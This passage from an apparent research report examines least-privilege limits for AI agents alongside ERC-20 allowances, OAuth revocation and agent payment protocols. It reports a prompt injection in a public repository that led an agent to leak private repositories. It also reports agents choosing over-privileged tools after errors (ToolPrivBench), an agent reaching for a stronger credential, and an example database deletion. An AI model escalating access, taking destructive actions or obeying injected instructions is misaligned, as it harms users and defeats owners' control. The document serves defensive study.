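| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 61 | 27 |

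The first can access less and the second can change less, so which one is safer depends on whether the owner is more worried about leaked or damaged data.

Google's catalogue covers 517 APIs, the interfaces through which programs use its services. Xu found more than one minimal set of scopes for 3.2% of the tasks built from it, compared with about 30% for Microsoft Graph, which provides access to Microsoft's workplace services. The tasks came from the structure of the catalogues, so the percentages don't measure how often working agents face a choice between minimal sets. They do suggest that the scopes a provider chooses to offer make a large difference to how often a task has more than one.

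Of two minimal permission sets for editing a message in Microsoft Teams, one permits 6 operations and the other 265. Microsoft's privilege ratings don't always reflect such gaps. Two permissions for managing OAuth grants both have the top rating of 4, although one reaches 355 endpoints (the addresses at which a service accepts requests) and the other 11.

Xu also asked six language models to choose from lists that mixed minimal and larger sets. They chose a minimal set 99% of the time, but chose the one with the fewest operations only 74% of the time. In 22% of choices, another option was no worse on any of Xu's four risk measures and better on at least one. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permission.

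### What MCP requires

Under the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), each server defines its own scopes, such as `files:read`. That revision was still current in September, according to WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026). Zhou and Zhang describe the resulting permissions as coarse-grained, but MCP lets a server decide which scopes a call needs by looking at the call's inputs. A mail server could therefore require an extra scope for messages to people outside Alice's company.

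Under the Model Context Protocol, a server should specify which scopes a client needs when the client first connects. If it doesn't, the client should request every scope in the server's `scopes_supported` list. This list is meant to cover only basic functions, but if a developer lists everything the server can do, full access becomes the default, much as unlimited approvals did on Ethereum.

If a later call needs more access, the server should name all the missing scopes at once, so that the user doesn't have to approve them one by one. The client should retry the call only a few times. Nearly all of this is recommended, not required. One of the few requirements is that a server recognise when a broad scope already includes a narrower one.

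An agent could end up with more access than the whole task needed, because clients keep their earlier scopes when they ask for more. Xu simulated 23,448 sequences of calls to Google services and found that an agent that takes the narrowest option at each step ends with a minimal set of scopes for the whole sequence in about 99% of cases.

The agent can still use each scope after finishing the step that needed it. WorkOS, which sells login and access software, gives the example of an agent that deletes a production database with an administrator scope granted three hours earlier. MCP has no standard way for the server to require a person's confirmation before a deletion like this.

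### What current products let owners restrict

GitHub offers an MCP server that lets coding agents work with its repositories. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) reports that if the user connects it with an older type of token that has the `repo` scope, the agent can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. Summarising the open issues in one repository requires only two read-only tools.

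In a reported demonstration of how an attacker could exploit this, an instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. GitHub's newer fine-grained tokens can limit the agent to reading one repository, which would have prevented the leak.

NVIDIA's OpenShell limits what an agent's programs can access. A policy file lists which network destinations each program may connect to and which directories the agent may read or change. In NVIDIA's example, the programs that install Python packages can't reach GitHub, and the Claude program can't reach the package index.

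| Product | What the owner can choose | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's MCP server with a fine-grained token | Which repositories, and whether the agent may read or write | Make any permitted kind of change in those repositories |
| NVIDIA OpenShell | Which program may contact which destination, and which directories the agent may use | Send harmful requests to a permitted destination, unless another control stops them |
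| Railway's OAuth connection | Which workspaces or projects to share | Use any operation that its scopes allow there |

These products limit where an agent can act and, in some cases, what kind of action it can take. The same kinds of limit on an email agent would not restrict it to one recipient. LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's Agent Toolkit, which are widely used for building agents, have a similar gap. By default, they control which functions an agent can call, but they don't check whether the user authorised the values in each call.

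*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes several places to apply least privilege. For Alice's invoice, a system could hide unrelated tools from the agent, check whether the current step needs the mail tool, and check the recipient and attachment. It could also limit how much invoice data reaches the model, and give any second agent less access than the first. The recipient check would do the most to prevent misdirected mail, but it requires software that can identify the recipient in a request.

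### Caps and rate limits

A cap on the number of messages is the nearest equivalent of a token allowance for Alice's agent. If the agent may send only one email, an attacker can't use it to write to all her customers. But one email could carry her whole customer list, so a useful cap might also have to limit the size or number of attachments.

Some experimental systems already work this way. ToolFence, which Zhou and Zhang's survey covers, checks an agent's calls against a budget and verifies where sensitive values came from. Another system, Bounded Agents, tracks budgets and permitted actions over a whole session.

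A rate limit is weaker than an allowance because it refills. If an agent may send *b* messages at once and the limit refills by *r* messages an hour, it can send up to *b + rt* messages in *t* hours. With *b* = 5 and *r* = 2, it can send up to 53 messages in a day, whereas a fixed allowance of five would stop it at five. The rate limit mainly gives Alice time to notice a problem.

Neither kind of limit keeps an agent to its task. Sharma and colleagues point out that under a $500 cap, an agent told to pay $100 could pay $499. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, add that the price of a purchase is a poor guide to what the agent can do with it. An agent might spend its permitted $20 on a computer meant only to read data, and receive one with administrator access. A refund would restore its budget but wouldn't necessarily remove the access. Zhu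 and Wang propose withholding each acquired resource from the agent until the system has checked what the resource can do.

### Why agents choose more power than they need

Even within suitable limits, an agent can often choose among several permitted tools. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents make that choice with a benchmark called ToolPrivBench. Each of its 544 scenarios gives the agent a task and six tools, any of which can complete it. Three are ordinary, and three have more privilege than the task needs. For example, an agent asked to change an employee's manager can use the normal personnel system or write directly to the database.

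The ordinary tools sometimes return temporary errors that have nothing to do with permissions. Using a more powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones counted as a failure. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate, at 64.9%.

Errors made the problem much worse. GPT-5.2 started with a more powerful tool in 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. The agent at PocketOS also turned to a more powerful credential after a problem with the one it had, though one case can't establish a pattern.

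Yang and colleagues suggest that repeated errors make a model less confident in the ordinary tools. Their experiment shows when agents switch, but it can't confirm this explanation. They also found that training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help, as it reduced one model's failure rate from 68.8% to 62.5% but raised another's from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training models to choose the least powerful tool that can do the task worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0% with little effect on its general abilities.

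### Elastic least privilege

Agents may also choose badly because nothing tells them how much power each tool gives them. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose elastic least privilege, in which an agent starts with little access and uses a limited budget to borrow more. The agent sees how much of the budget each permission uses and can save budget by returning permissions it no longer needs. The owner caps how much the agent can borrow, and each loan has a time limit.

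The price depends on the kind of access and on what the agent already has. In the researchers' example, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. A multiplier makes access more expensive as the agent approaches a forbidden combination:

cost per minute = *s* × (sum of the weights), where *s* = 1 / (1 − *φ*)

Here *φ* is the fraction of the forbidden combination already present. The combination has three parts: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send information or make changes outside the system. Repeated requests add a penalty, which the calculation below omits.

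Alice's invoice is sensitive, so permission to read it adds one of the three parts. This makes *s* 1.5, and the agent uses 1.5 units a minute. Permission to send mail has a weight of 3 and adds a second part, which raises *s* to 3. With both permissions, the agent would use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, or 24 units in two minutes. The researchers' example budget is 600 units.

If the agent had also opened an email from Bob, which counts as untrusted input, the system would refuse permission to send, however much budget was left. This would stop a malicious email from making the agent leak an invoice, but it would also stop the agent from answering Bob's ordinary request for a copy. To allow such replies, the researchers propose having the owner approve an exception or having a trusted step pass cleaned data to a separate session.

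The budget refills, so it works like a rate limit on access. It limits how much extra access the agent can hold and for how long, but not how much harm the agent does in that time. The proposal also assumes that every route to Alice's data goes through the system. A forgotten token in a file, like the one at PocketOS, would bypass the system.

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the full system with a simulation but have not tested it with real agents. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) later tested one part of it, showing agents a cost for each tool. The researchers ran eight models on ToolPrivBench and labelled each tool with its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10. In some runs they also told the model to prefer the least powerful tool that would do the job and to retry after an error. The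 models could ignore both the labels and the instructions.

The table shows results for the five larger models. In each cell, the first figure is for runs with neither labels nor the instruction, and the second is for runs with both.

| Model | Used a more powerful tool too early | Finished using only ordinary tools | Finished by any means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% → 2.9% | 18.8% → 51.1% | 96.0% → 90.4% |
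| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% → 0.9% | 3.9% → 30.7% | 66.7% → 82.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% → 1.7% | 5.5% → 30.7% | 92.8% → 87.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% → 0.0% | 50.9% → 65.8% | 66.9% → 68.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% → 0.9% | 11.9% → 20.0% | 19.9% → 23.3% |

Labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. On Qwen3.5-397B, they reduced early use by 19.3 percentage points, but later use rose by 15.1 points. The model tried all three ordinary tools once, then switched to a powerful one, even though retrying any of the three would have worked. The instruction to retry did more to prevent the switch.

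The content of the labels mattered. When the researchers labelled tools with their response times instead, early use of powerful tools did not fall significantly for any model and rose significantly for two. Even with both the labels and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool at some point in 39.3% of scenarios. Newer models may behave differently, but Parkinson and colleagues conclude that visible costs should complement enforced limits and cannot replace them.

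### Do narrow permissions make tasks fail?

Exact token approvals sometimes fail because a user didn't foresee a fee, and narrow agent permissions can fail because a user didn't foresee what access the agent would need. A GitHub token that lets an agent read one repository is enough for summarising that repository's issues. If the user then asks the agent to fix a failing build, it needs permission to change the code, and the task after that may involve another repository.

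In the labelling experiment, steering models towards less powerful tools had mixed effects on task completion. Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K2.5 completed about five percentage points fewer tasks with labels and the instruction, while DeepSeek-v3.2 completed about 15 points more. With labels alone, the small model Llama-3.1-8B completed 45.2% of tasks, down from 82.0% without labels, and called tools that didn't exist in 296 scenarios, up from 96.

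These figures show the effect of encouraging restraint, since the experiment never removed a tool. They also show that an agent can fail even when its permissions are adequate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each ordinary tool once, received three temporary errors, and stopped to report the problem. It finished only 19.9% of tasks, although the ordinary tools could have completed them all. The instruction alone raised this to 32.0%. An owner who gave the agent more powerful tools because of its low completion rate would have misunderstood the cause.

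PAuth provides the closest measurement of enforced limits. With the original wording, 29 of its 100 tasks required a question to the user, who could still let them continue. The objection is therefore partly about interruptions, and how much they matter depends on how often they occur and whether people read the questions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends that researchers measure wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

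How much an interruption matters also depends on the mistake it might prevent. If Bob's address has changed and the invoice bounces, an agent that can email only the old address has to check with Alice. An agent with a send-only scope could try another address it found for someone called Bob, and Alice might not find out until the wrong person had her invoice.

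## When should a permission end, and does revocation work?

Even a narrow permission can outlast its purpose. If Alice lets her agent email only Bob so that it can send him an invoice, the agent no longer needs that access once he has the invoice. After that, the access is mostly useful to someone who takes control of the agent. The same is true of an unspent ERC-20 allowance.

### Finding and revoking an approval

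Alice can revoke an allowance by paying a gas fee to set it to zero, but first she has to know it exists. ERC-20 has no function that lists all of an owner's spenders, so a tool has to search the ledger for her past approvals and check which are still in force.

Revoke.cash does this on more than 100 blockchains. Alice connects her wallet or types in her address, sees her approvals and picks which to cancel. A separate checker compares her approvals with a list of known exploits. Some wallets have a similar list built in. Rabby also shows how many addresses have revoked a contract's permission in the past 24 hours, because a high number often means an attack is under way.

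Each revocation used to need its own transaction. EIP-7702 now lets an account combine several in one. Revoke.cash's review of the year, *2025* (Kalis, 2025), says this has cut the time spent revoking from minutes to seconds.

Disconnecting a wallet from a website does not revoke its token approvals. According to Revoke.cash's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it only stops the site from seeing the wallet's address. Keeping the private key on a hardware device doesn't protect the tokens either, because a thief with an approval doesn't need the key. Revocation can't recover tokens that a thief has already taken.

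### How often people revoke

Wang and colleagues found about 450,000 revocations on Ethereum up to July 2021, or 1.8% of approval transactions. Only 2.4% of accounts that had sent an approval transaction had ever revoked an approval. Revoke.cash now reports more than 2 million users and 20 million revoked approvals. Those totals suggest that revocation has become much more common, but they don't give a new rate because they cover many blockchains and there is no matching count of approvals.

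Even people who have lost tokens often leave the approval in place. Chen and colleagues randomly sampled 5,000 victims of approval phishing and found that 26% had revoked the approval, 33% had moved everything to another address and 40% had done neither. Some of that last group may have abandoned an empty account.

Sheng and colleagues followed samples of allowances for 30 days after security incidents became public. The table shows how many of the allowances that started above zero were explicitly set to zero.

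| Incident | Allowances above zero | Set to zero | When developers closed the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maestro, 2023 | 45 | 0 | 32 minutes before disclosure |
| Dolomite, 2024 | 85 | 1 | 7 minutes before disclosure |
| Socket, 2024 | 37 | 9 | 6 minutes after disclosure |
| LI.FI, 2024 | 81 | 2 | 24 minutes after disclosure |
| Sushi, 2023 | 5 | 3 | Unknown |
| Unibot, 2023 | 44 | 44 | Not confirmed |
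| Multichain, 2022 | 19 | 8 | Not confirmed |

In the four incidents with a confirmed fix, owners revoked only 12 of 248 allowances. That may have been reasonable, since fixing the spender's contract protects every owner at once. Many people later approved the repaired contracts. For example, owners made roughly 7,000 to 8,300 new USDC approvals to LI.FI's contract in the 30 days after disclosure.

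Unibot's users couldn't count on a fix, and revocation was slow. Half of the sampled allowances were still in place five and a half hours after disclosure, and the last remained for almost 21 hours. An account linked to Unibot had announced after less than two hours that revocations were complete. The announcement suggests that the project did some of the revoking itself, which might explain why Unibot's revocation rate was so much higher than the others'.

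Timing mattered at Multichain too. More than 13 days after the flaw became public, one wallet received 1.4 WETH, a token version of ether. Someone used the old contract to move the money out in the next transaction, and the owner revoked the approval 335 seconds later. The researchers don't know whether that person was a thief or a rescuer.

Owners also have trouble telling whether an old approval is still dangerous. Sheng and colleagues checked 403 allowances at four dates to see which ones a monitoring service should keep watching. Counting each check separately, 1,023 involved an allowance that might still be in force. Knowing in hindsight which flaws had been closed reduced this to 176. But the researchers could not confirm that the evidence of closure was available at the time, so a careful service would have had to keep watching in all 1,023 cases.

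### The race when an allowance changes

A spender who acts while a change to an allowance is pending can draw both the old amount and the new one, even if the owner is lowering the limit. Suppose Alice has approved Bill to spend 100 USDC and wants to lower the limit to 50. Bill sees her pending transaction and withdraws 100 before it goes through. Her transaction then sets the allowance to 50, and he withdraws another 50.

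Vladimirov and Khovratovich explain in *ERC20 API* that if Alice changes Bill's allowance from *N* to *M*, he can take up to *N + M*, because `approve` overwrites the allowance whether or not he has already used it.

| What Alice does | What happens if Bill withdraws 100 first | Most he can take |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the allowance to 50 | He gets a new allowance of 50 | 150 |
| Sets it to zero, then to 50 without checking | He still gets the new 50 | 150 |
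| Sets it to zero, then checks for a withdrawal | She sees that he has taken 100 and stops | 100 |
| Sets it to 50 only if it is still 100 | Her change fails, because the allowance is now zero | 100 |

The usual advice is to set the allowance to zero first, but this protects Alice only if she checks for a withdrawal before approving the new amount. She can't rely on the allowance itself, because it will be zero whether or not Bill has withdrawn the money. Tether's USDT doesn't allow owners to replace one non-zero allowance with another, according to the forum thread *SafeERC20*. Owners therefore have to set the allowance to zero first, but they can still approve the new amount without checking for a withdrawal.

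The last row shows compare-and-set, a fix that Vladimirov and Khovratovich proposed but ERC-20 does not include. The race matters mainly when the spender is a person or a hostile contract, since an honest exchange's code wouldn't exploit it. It also adds little to the danger of an unlimited approval, which already lets the spender take the owner's full balance of that token.

Two draft extensions to ERC-20 would leave fewer allowances to revoke. The *Temporary Approval Extension for ERC-20* would limit an approval to the transaction that creates it. Alice's account would have to combine the approval and the swap in one transaction, but no allowance would remain afterwards. *ERC-7410* (Zakeri Rad, Boudjemaa and Hammoud, 2023) would instead let the spender reduce its own allowance. An exchange could then give up whatever it hadn't used, though a dishonest one would have no reason to.

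### Automatic revocation

Before July 2026, Revoke.cash could help only people who heard about an exploit and came to the site in time. It now sells a service that watches a customer's approvals and cancels risky ones. In *How Auto-Revoking Works Under the Hood*, Kalis (2026) lists three triggers for cancellation: a known exploit of the spender, a high risk score, and an approval older than a set age (180 days by default).

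The service needs its own standing permission, which lasts up to ten years but can only be used to cancel approvals. If thieves stole the key on Revoke.cash's servers, they could cancel approvals that customers still wanted, but they couldn't take any tokens. A long-lived permission can be fairly safe if its worst use does little harm.

Automatic revocation still depends on someone identifying the exploit first. Revoke.cash's *How Auto-Revoking Works* says an attacker may act before the service does. SwapNet's largest victim lost $13.34 million within about 24 seconds, which left almost no time for a service to respond.

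How much revocation reduces losses overall is also unclear. Kalis counted nine approval exploits in 2025, with just over $6 million stolen, compared with $80 million in 2024. He says it is uncertain whether better security practices caused the fall. A few weeks later, the SwapNet theft alone exceeded the 2025 total.

### What an end date adds

A permission that expires needs no action from its owner. Alice doesn't have to remember it, hear about an attack or pay a fee. To see how much the length of a permission matters, suppose the holder has a 0.01% chance each day of being compromised. The chance of at least one compromise in *n* days is:

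1 − (1 − 0.0001)<sup>*n*</sup>

| How long the permission lasts | Chance that the holder is compromised in that time |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.01% |
| 30 days | 0.3% |
| 180 days | 1.8% |
| 1 year | 3.6% |
| 10 years | 31% |

The 0.01% is only an illustration. The formula also assumes that the chance is the same every day and that each day is independent, but real risks change. A contract that has held large sums for years without an attack may be safer than a new one, while an abandoned service can become more dangerous, as BarnBridge did. Several permissions can also fail together if the same company holds them, as happened at Drift.

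Short permissions reduce Alice's risk only if she goes some days without one. If she renews a one-day permission every day for a year, her risk is 3.6% again. If she needs the exchange on only ten days that year, ten one-day permissions reduce it to about 0.1%.

The end date must also apply to the permission itself, unlike the deadline in an ERC-2612 permit. A one-year limit on BarnBridge approvals would have ended them long before the 2026 theft, whether or not their owners remembered them. Owners still need revocation for emergencies. If Alice learns today that an exchange has been hacked, she shouldn't have to wait until next month for her approval to expire.

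### Revoking an OAuth grant

When Alice disconnects an agent in her mail provider's settings, she pays no fee, but the agent may not lose access immediately. Many services check an access token by verifying the provider's signature and the expiry time in the token. They don't contact the authorization server, so they keep accepting the token after Alice disconnects the agent. If the agent received a one-hour token at 10:00 and she disconnects it at 10:05, the token may work until 11:00. That could leave 55 minutes for misuse, and the thief at Cloudflare copied its support cases in just over three minutes.

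The mail server could check each token with the authorization server before accepting it. Revoked tokens would then stop working immediately, but every request would need an extra lookup. The alternative is to make access tokens expire sooner.

An application can cancel a token by sending it to the authorization server under OAuth's revocation standard, RFC 7009. If it sends a refresh token, the server should also cancel the access tokens from the same grant if it can. If it sends an access token, the server may leave the refresh token in place, and the application can then use that to get another access token. An honest application can cancel its tokens this way when a task ends, but Alice can't rely on this if an attacker controls the application.

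Refresh tokens also weaken the protection of expiry, because a thief who can use one can keep getting new access tokens. For applications that can't keep a secret, such as programs on a user's own computer, the OAuth 2.1 draft says refresh tokens must either be bound to a key or be replaced after every use. With replacement, if a thief and the real application both use the same token, the second one to do so will present a token that has already been replaced. The server can then detect the theft and end the grant.

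Some companies can't revoke one agent's access without cutting off every other agent that uses the same API key. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) report in *AI Identity* that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, while only 21.9% give agents identities of their own.

Companies also have to deal with anything an intruder took while the access worked. After the Vercel breach, Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* advised companies to revoke the Context.ai grant and replace linked credentials. Revocation doesn't undo what an agent has already done, either.

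### Binding a token to its holder

Only the approved spender can use an ERC-20 allowance, and an OAuth token can be restricted in a similar way. Under a standard called DPoP, the application creates a private key and the authorization server ties the token to it. The application must then sign a fresh proof with that key for every request, so the service rejects requests from a thief who has only the token.

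Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by Cloudflare, recommends such tokens for agents. The software that carries out the agent's tool calls holds the key. The language model never sees it, so a malicious web page can't trick the model into revealing it.

The confused deputy problem remains, because the page can still trick the model into asking for a harmful action, which the surrounding software may sign as usual. Silverlock points out that the proof covers the request's type and address, but not its body or the tool's inputs. It can show that Alice's agent is contacting the mail server, but not that the message is the one she wanted. An intruder who controls both the key and the token can also sign valid requests, so binding would not necessarily have helped after a break-in like the one at Context.ai.

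### When agents pass access to other agents

Suppose Alice gives an assistant access to her invoices, and the assistant asks a bookkeeping agent to check them. If Alice then disconnects the assistant, the bookkeeping agent may still have a working token. Otsuka and colleagues say that OAuth handles a single step of delegation well but has no method for longer chains.

One OAuth extension, token exchange, lets an agent swap its token for one meant for another agent or service. Silverlock notes that the new token can record each agent in the chain, which helps an investigator find out who acted for whom. But the extension doesn't guarantee that cancelling the original token cancels the new one, so each provider has to arrange that itself.

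VERA, one of several proposals Zhou and Zhang describe for controlling such chains, records who has given access to whom and can cancel a single link. A shared agent keeps working as long as another independent chain of authorization leads to it. If Bob has separately authorized the bookkeeping agent, Alice can withdraw her authorization without cutting him off.

CAPMAS uses tokens that each agent can narrow but not widen before passing them on. If one of the limits is an end date, every later agent has to stop by then, even if nobody tells it that the task is over. This makes expiry especially useful in a long chain, where a cancellation might fail to reach every agent.

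Revoke.cash's automatic service already uses a chain of two permissions. Customers authorise an account whose key the company keeps offline, and that account authorises the wallets on the company's servers. A single contract checks both permissions whenever a server cancels an approval. Customers can revoke the first permission without the company's help. If a server's key leaks, the company can revoke the second without customers having to sign anything new. Agents often work across several companies' systems, which have no shared contract to check the whole chain.

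Cancelling every token may still leave work in a queue. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent that queues an approved order just before its trading limit falls. In Shajari's system, each approval carries a version number that goes up whenever the agent's authority changes. The order has version 41 and the current version is 42, so the system rejects the order and requires a new check. Shajari tested this with a simulated broker. The test shows that the mechanism can work in one setting, but not how well it would work across many companies' services.

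### Long tasks and renewal

Short-lived permissions are awkward for long tasks. An agent working overnight for six hours with credentials that last ten minutes needs 35 renewals. Alice would have to stay awake to approve each one, but renewing them automatically for as long as the agent asks would recreate a standing permission.

Silverlock proposes automatic renewal with a fixed limit. Alice, or a company policy, sets the task's scope and maximum duration at the start. The credential expires every few minutes, and each renewal checks that the agent still has permission for the task. Renewal can't add access or extend the maximum duration. A stolen credential soon stops working, and the agent loses access at the end even if nobody remembers to revoke it.

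If a task outlasts its permission, someone has to authorise a new one, and the agent may have to stop partway through. An outage in the system that issues credentials could also interrupt the task. Owners may respond by setting long time limits, but even a week is much shorter than the life of many forgotten grants.

Some permissions should end before the task does. In Silverlock's example, an agent compares a payment company's report with a firm's own accounts every night. The agent starts with permission to read the report and accounts, contact the payment company's support desk and post a summary to the finance team. After the agent fetches the confidential report, the system removes the agent's access to the support desk before letting the model read the report. When a malicious note in the accounts later tells the agent to send the full account history to support, the agent tries to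 do so and the system blocks it.

A time limit alone would not have stopped this, because the attack came during the task. The agent also can't get the access back until someone authorises a new task. Silverlock acknowledges that such broad rules will also block harmless actions. For example, if the report contained a real error, the agent could not ask the support desk about it that night.

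## Can an agent's payment authority be limited to one purchase?

A purchase should be easier to limit than most of an agent's work, because the seller, item and price are normally fixed before payment. Suppose Alice asks her agent to buy a 10 USDC market report from an online publisher. The agent needs authority only to pay that publisher 10 USDC for that report, once, within the next few minutes.

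Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) can include these limits in mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy. But if Alice pays in USDC, the USDC contract checks only the message her wallet signs, not her mandates, and the usual message leaves out some of her limits.

### The purchase under AP2

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two mandates for each purchase. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the merchant checks it. The payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom, and from which card or account. The credential provider, the company that supplies Alice's payment methods, checks the payment mandate.

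If Alice is present, the purchase has five steps.

1. The agent selects the report, and the publisher returns a signed checkout showing the item and price.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to a trusted surface, a screen that ordinary code controls without a language model.
3. Alice reads the details there and signs. Each mandate includes a hash of the publisher's checkout, which is a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the item or price.
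4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment credential.
5. The publisher compares the checkout mandate with the checkout it signed, and its payment processor checks that the credential is for the same purchase.

AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the agent can draft these mandates but can't sign them for Alice. If the agent later tried to use them for a different checkout, the hash wouldn't match and the publisher would have to refuse the order.

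Alice can also let the agent shop alone by signing open mandates in advance, which set limits instead of final details. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes limits on merchants, items, amounts, payment dates and total spending. In one example, an agent may buy a pair of gold sneakers from one shop for up to $200, and the mandates expire after an hour. When the agent finds a matching offer, it fills in the details and signs with its own key. The open mandates specify that key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without the key.

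An agent might try to use the same open mandates for several purchases, but AP2 forbids it to present them again unless it has received a rejection. An attacker who controlled the agent could ignore that rule, so the credential provider would need its own record of which mandates the agent had already used.

### How x402 collects the money

AP2 works with several payment methods, including cards and x402, a protocol for paying over the web. Coinbase created x402 and later contributed it to a foundation with 40 members, including Google, Visa and Mastercard, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). The name comes from 402, the web status code for "Payment Required".

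When Alice's agent requests the report, the publisher's server responds with that code and the payment terms. According to x402's *Payment Schemes*, these include the amount, the token, the recipient's address and a time limit. Alice's wallet signs a payment message, and the agent repeats its request with the signature attached.

A service called a facilitator checks the signature, submits it to the ledger and pays the gas. The facilitator does not hold the money, as Cloudflare's x402 documentation points out. The ledger lists its address as the transaction's sender, but the payer is the person who signed the message, according to *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026).

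For USDC, the message usually follows EIP-3009, a draft standard also known as ERC-3009. *ERC-3009* (Kim, Britz and Knott, 2020) criticises allowances for encouraging unlimited approvals. A signature under this standard authorises one transfer and creates no allowance. Alice's wallet describes the transfer in six fields.

| Field | Alice's entry | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| `from` | Her own address | Who pays |
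| `to` | The publisher's address | Who receives the money |
| `value` | 10 USDC | The exact amount |
| `validAfter` | 12:00 today | The time after which the transfer can happen |
| `validBefore` | 12:05 today | The time by which it must happen |
| `nonce` | A random number | That the signature works only once |

The time limit applies to the transfer itself, unlike an ERC-2612 deadline. Because the nonce is random, Alice can sign several payments at once, and they can reach the ledger in any order. She can also cancel an unused signature if the cancellation reaches the ledger before the payment.

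The standard has two transfer functions, and each needs its own type of signature. Anyone can submit a signature made for `transferWithAuthorization`, but only the recipient can submit one made for `receiveWithAuthorization`. x402 normally uses the first so that a facilitator can submit the payment for the publisher. Alice's signature is therefore a bearer credential, but it can be used only for that one payment to the publisher.

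### The authority gap

You and colleagues compare what a mandate allows with what a signature makes possible, and call the difference the authority gap. Let *M* be Alice's mandate and *σ* the signature her wallet makes for it. *Allowed(M)* is the set of all sequences of transactions that respect the mandate, and *Possible(σ)* is the set that an attacker with the signature could bring about. The gap contains everything in the second set that is missing from the first:

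authority gap = *Possible(σ)* \ *Allowed(M)*

Alice's mandate allows at most one transfer, of exactly 10 USDC, to the publisher. The transfer must take place on the right blockchain within the time limit and count towards the right order. The facilitator she agreed to must submit it. If the gap is empty, the signature gives no authority beyond this.

You et al. look for nine ways a payment could break the mandate. The table shows whether each is possible under six methods, assuming an attacker may control the facilitator. In the first four methods, the facilitator is the approved spender. MandateLock is the researchers' own design.

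| What could go wrong | Unlimited approval | Exact approval | ERC-2612 permit | Permit2 transfer | EIP-3009 transfer | MandateLock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The money goes to someone other than the publisher | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| One transfer takes more than 10 USDC | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Several transfers together take more than 10 USDC | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
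| A transfer happens after the mandate expires | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Someone other than the chosen facilitator triggers the payment | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| The payment counts towards another order at the same price | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The payment happens on another blockchain | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| The spender can take more after the purchase | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
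| A payment goes through after a completed cancellation | No | No | No | No | No | No |

An exact approval does little more than limit the amount, because the token contract doesn't record the publisher, the order or the mandate's expiry. If Alice approves a dishonest facilitator for 10 USDC, it could send the money to itself, take it next month, or pay the publisher but claim the payment was for somebody else's 10 USDC order.

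The facilitator could also pay the publisher in two transfers of 5 USDC. This would break a mandate for a single payment of 10 USDC, but it isn't one of the nine violations in the table. A method could therefore block all nine and still leave an authority gap.

The Permit2 column leaves out Alice's underlying approval to the Permit2 contract, which remains after the purchase.

### Tests on copied contracts

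The late permit draws that You and colleagues tested were part of a larger set of trials. Using the same local copies of contracts from Base, they attempted all nine violations under twelve methods, including the six in the table, with 300 random mandates for each method.

The researchers skipped two of the 108 combinations of method and violation because Ethereum itself ties an approval transaction to one blockchain. They ran 31,800 trials across the other 106, and every result matched their predictions from the standards and the contracts' code.

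The 31,800 trials are closer to 106 separate checks, because all 300 trials of each combination had the same result. The same researchers wrote the predictions, the attacks and the scoring. A failed attack can't prove that no other attack would work, so the "No" entries depend on the analysis of the code as well as on the trials.

The researchers also found ways to close the two gaps in an EIP-3009 transfer. In one version, which needs no new contract, they replaced the random nonce with a hash of the mandate's terms. A merchant can calculate the same hash from its own order and reject a payment whose nonce doesn't match. With the random nonce, all 300 attempts to pass off a payment as settling another order succeeded, but none did with the hash.

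The other change, using `receiveWithAuthorization`, stopped all 300 attempts by outsiders to submit the payment. But the publisher then has to submit the payment and pay the gas itself, which is the facilitator's job in x402.

### What someone who copies the signature can do

To find out which function people use, You and colleagues sampled 26,653 USDC authorizations redeemed on Base between May and November 2026. At least 98.7% went through a route open to anyone who held the signature. The researchers could read the full details of 23,156 authorizations, and registered x402 facilitators had submitted 97.8% of those. None of these x402 payments used the recipient-only function.

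Coinbase's facilitator submitted most of the x402 payments, but 98.8% of the others were also open to any holder, so the pattern isn't peculiar to Coinbase. The median x402 payment was about half a cent and 99% were below one dollar, so Alice's purchase of 10 USDC would be unusually large.

The 98.7% is the share of payments that were exposed, whether or not anyone took advantage. A copied signature is also much less useful to a thief than a stolen allowance, because the thief can't use it to redirect the 10 USDC or increase the amount.

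Someone who obtains the signature, perhaps from the publisher's server, could still disrupt the purchase by submitting it before the facilitator does. The publisher would receive the money, but the facilitator's attempt would fail because the nonce had been used. The publisher might then conclude that Alice hadn't paid and withhold the report. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) confirmed in separate tests that an outsider can preempt a payment in this way.

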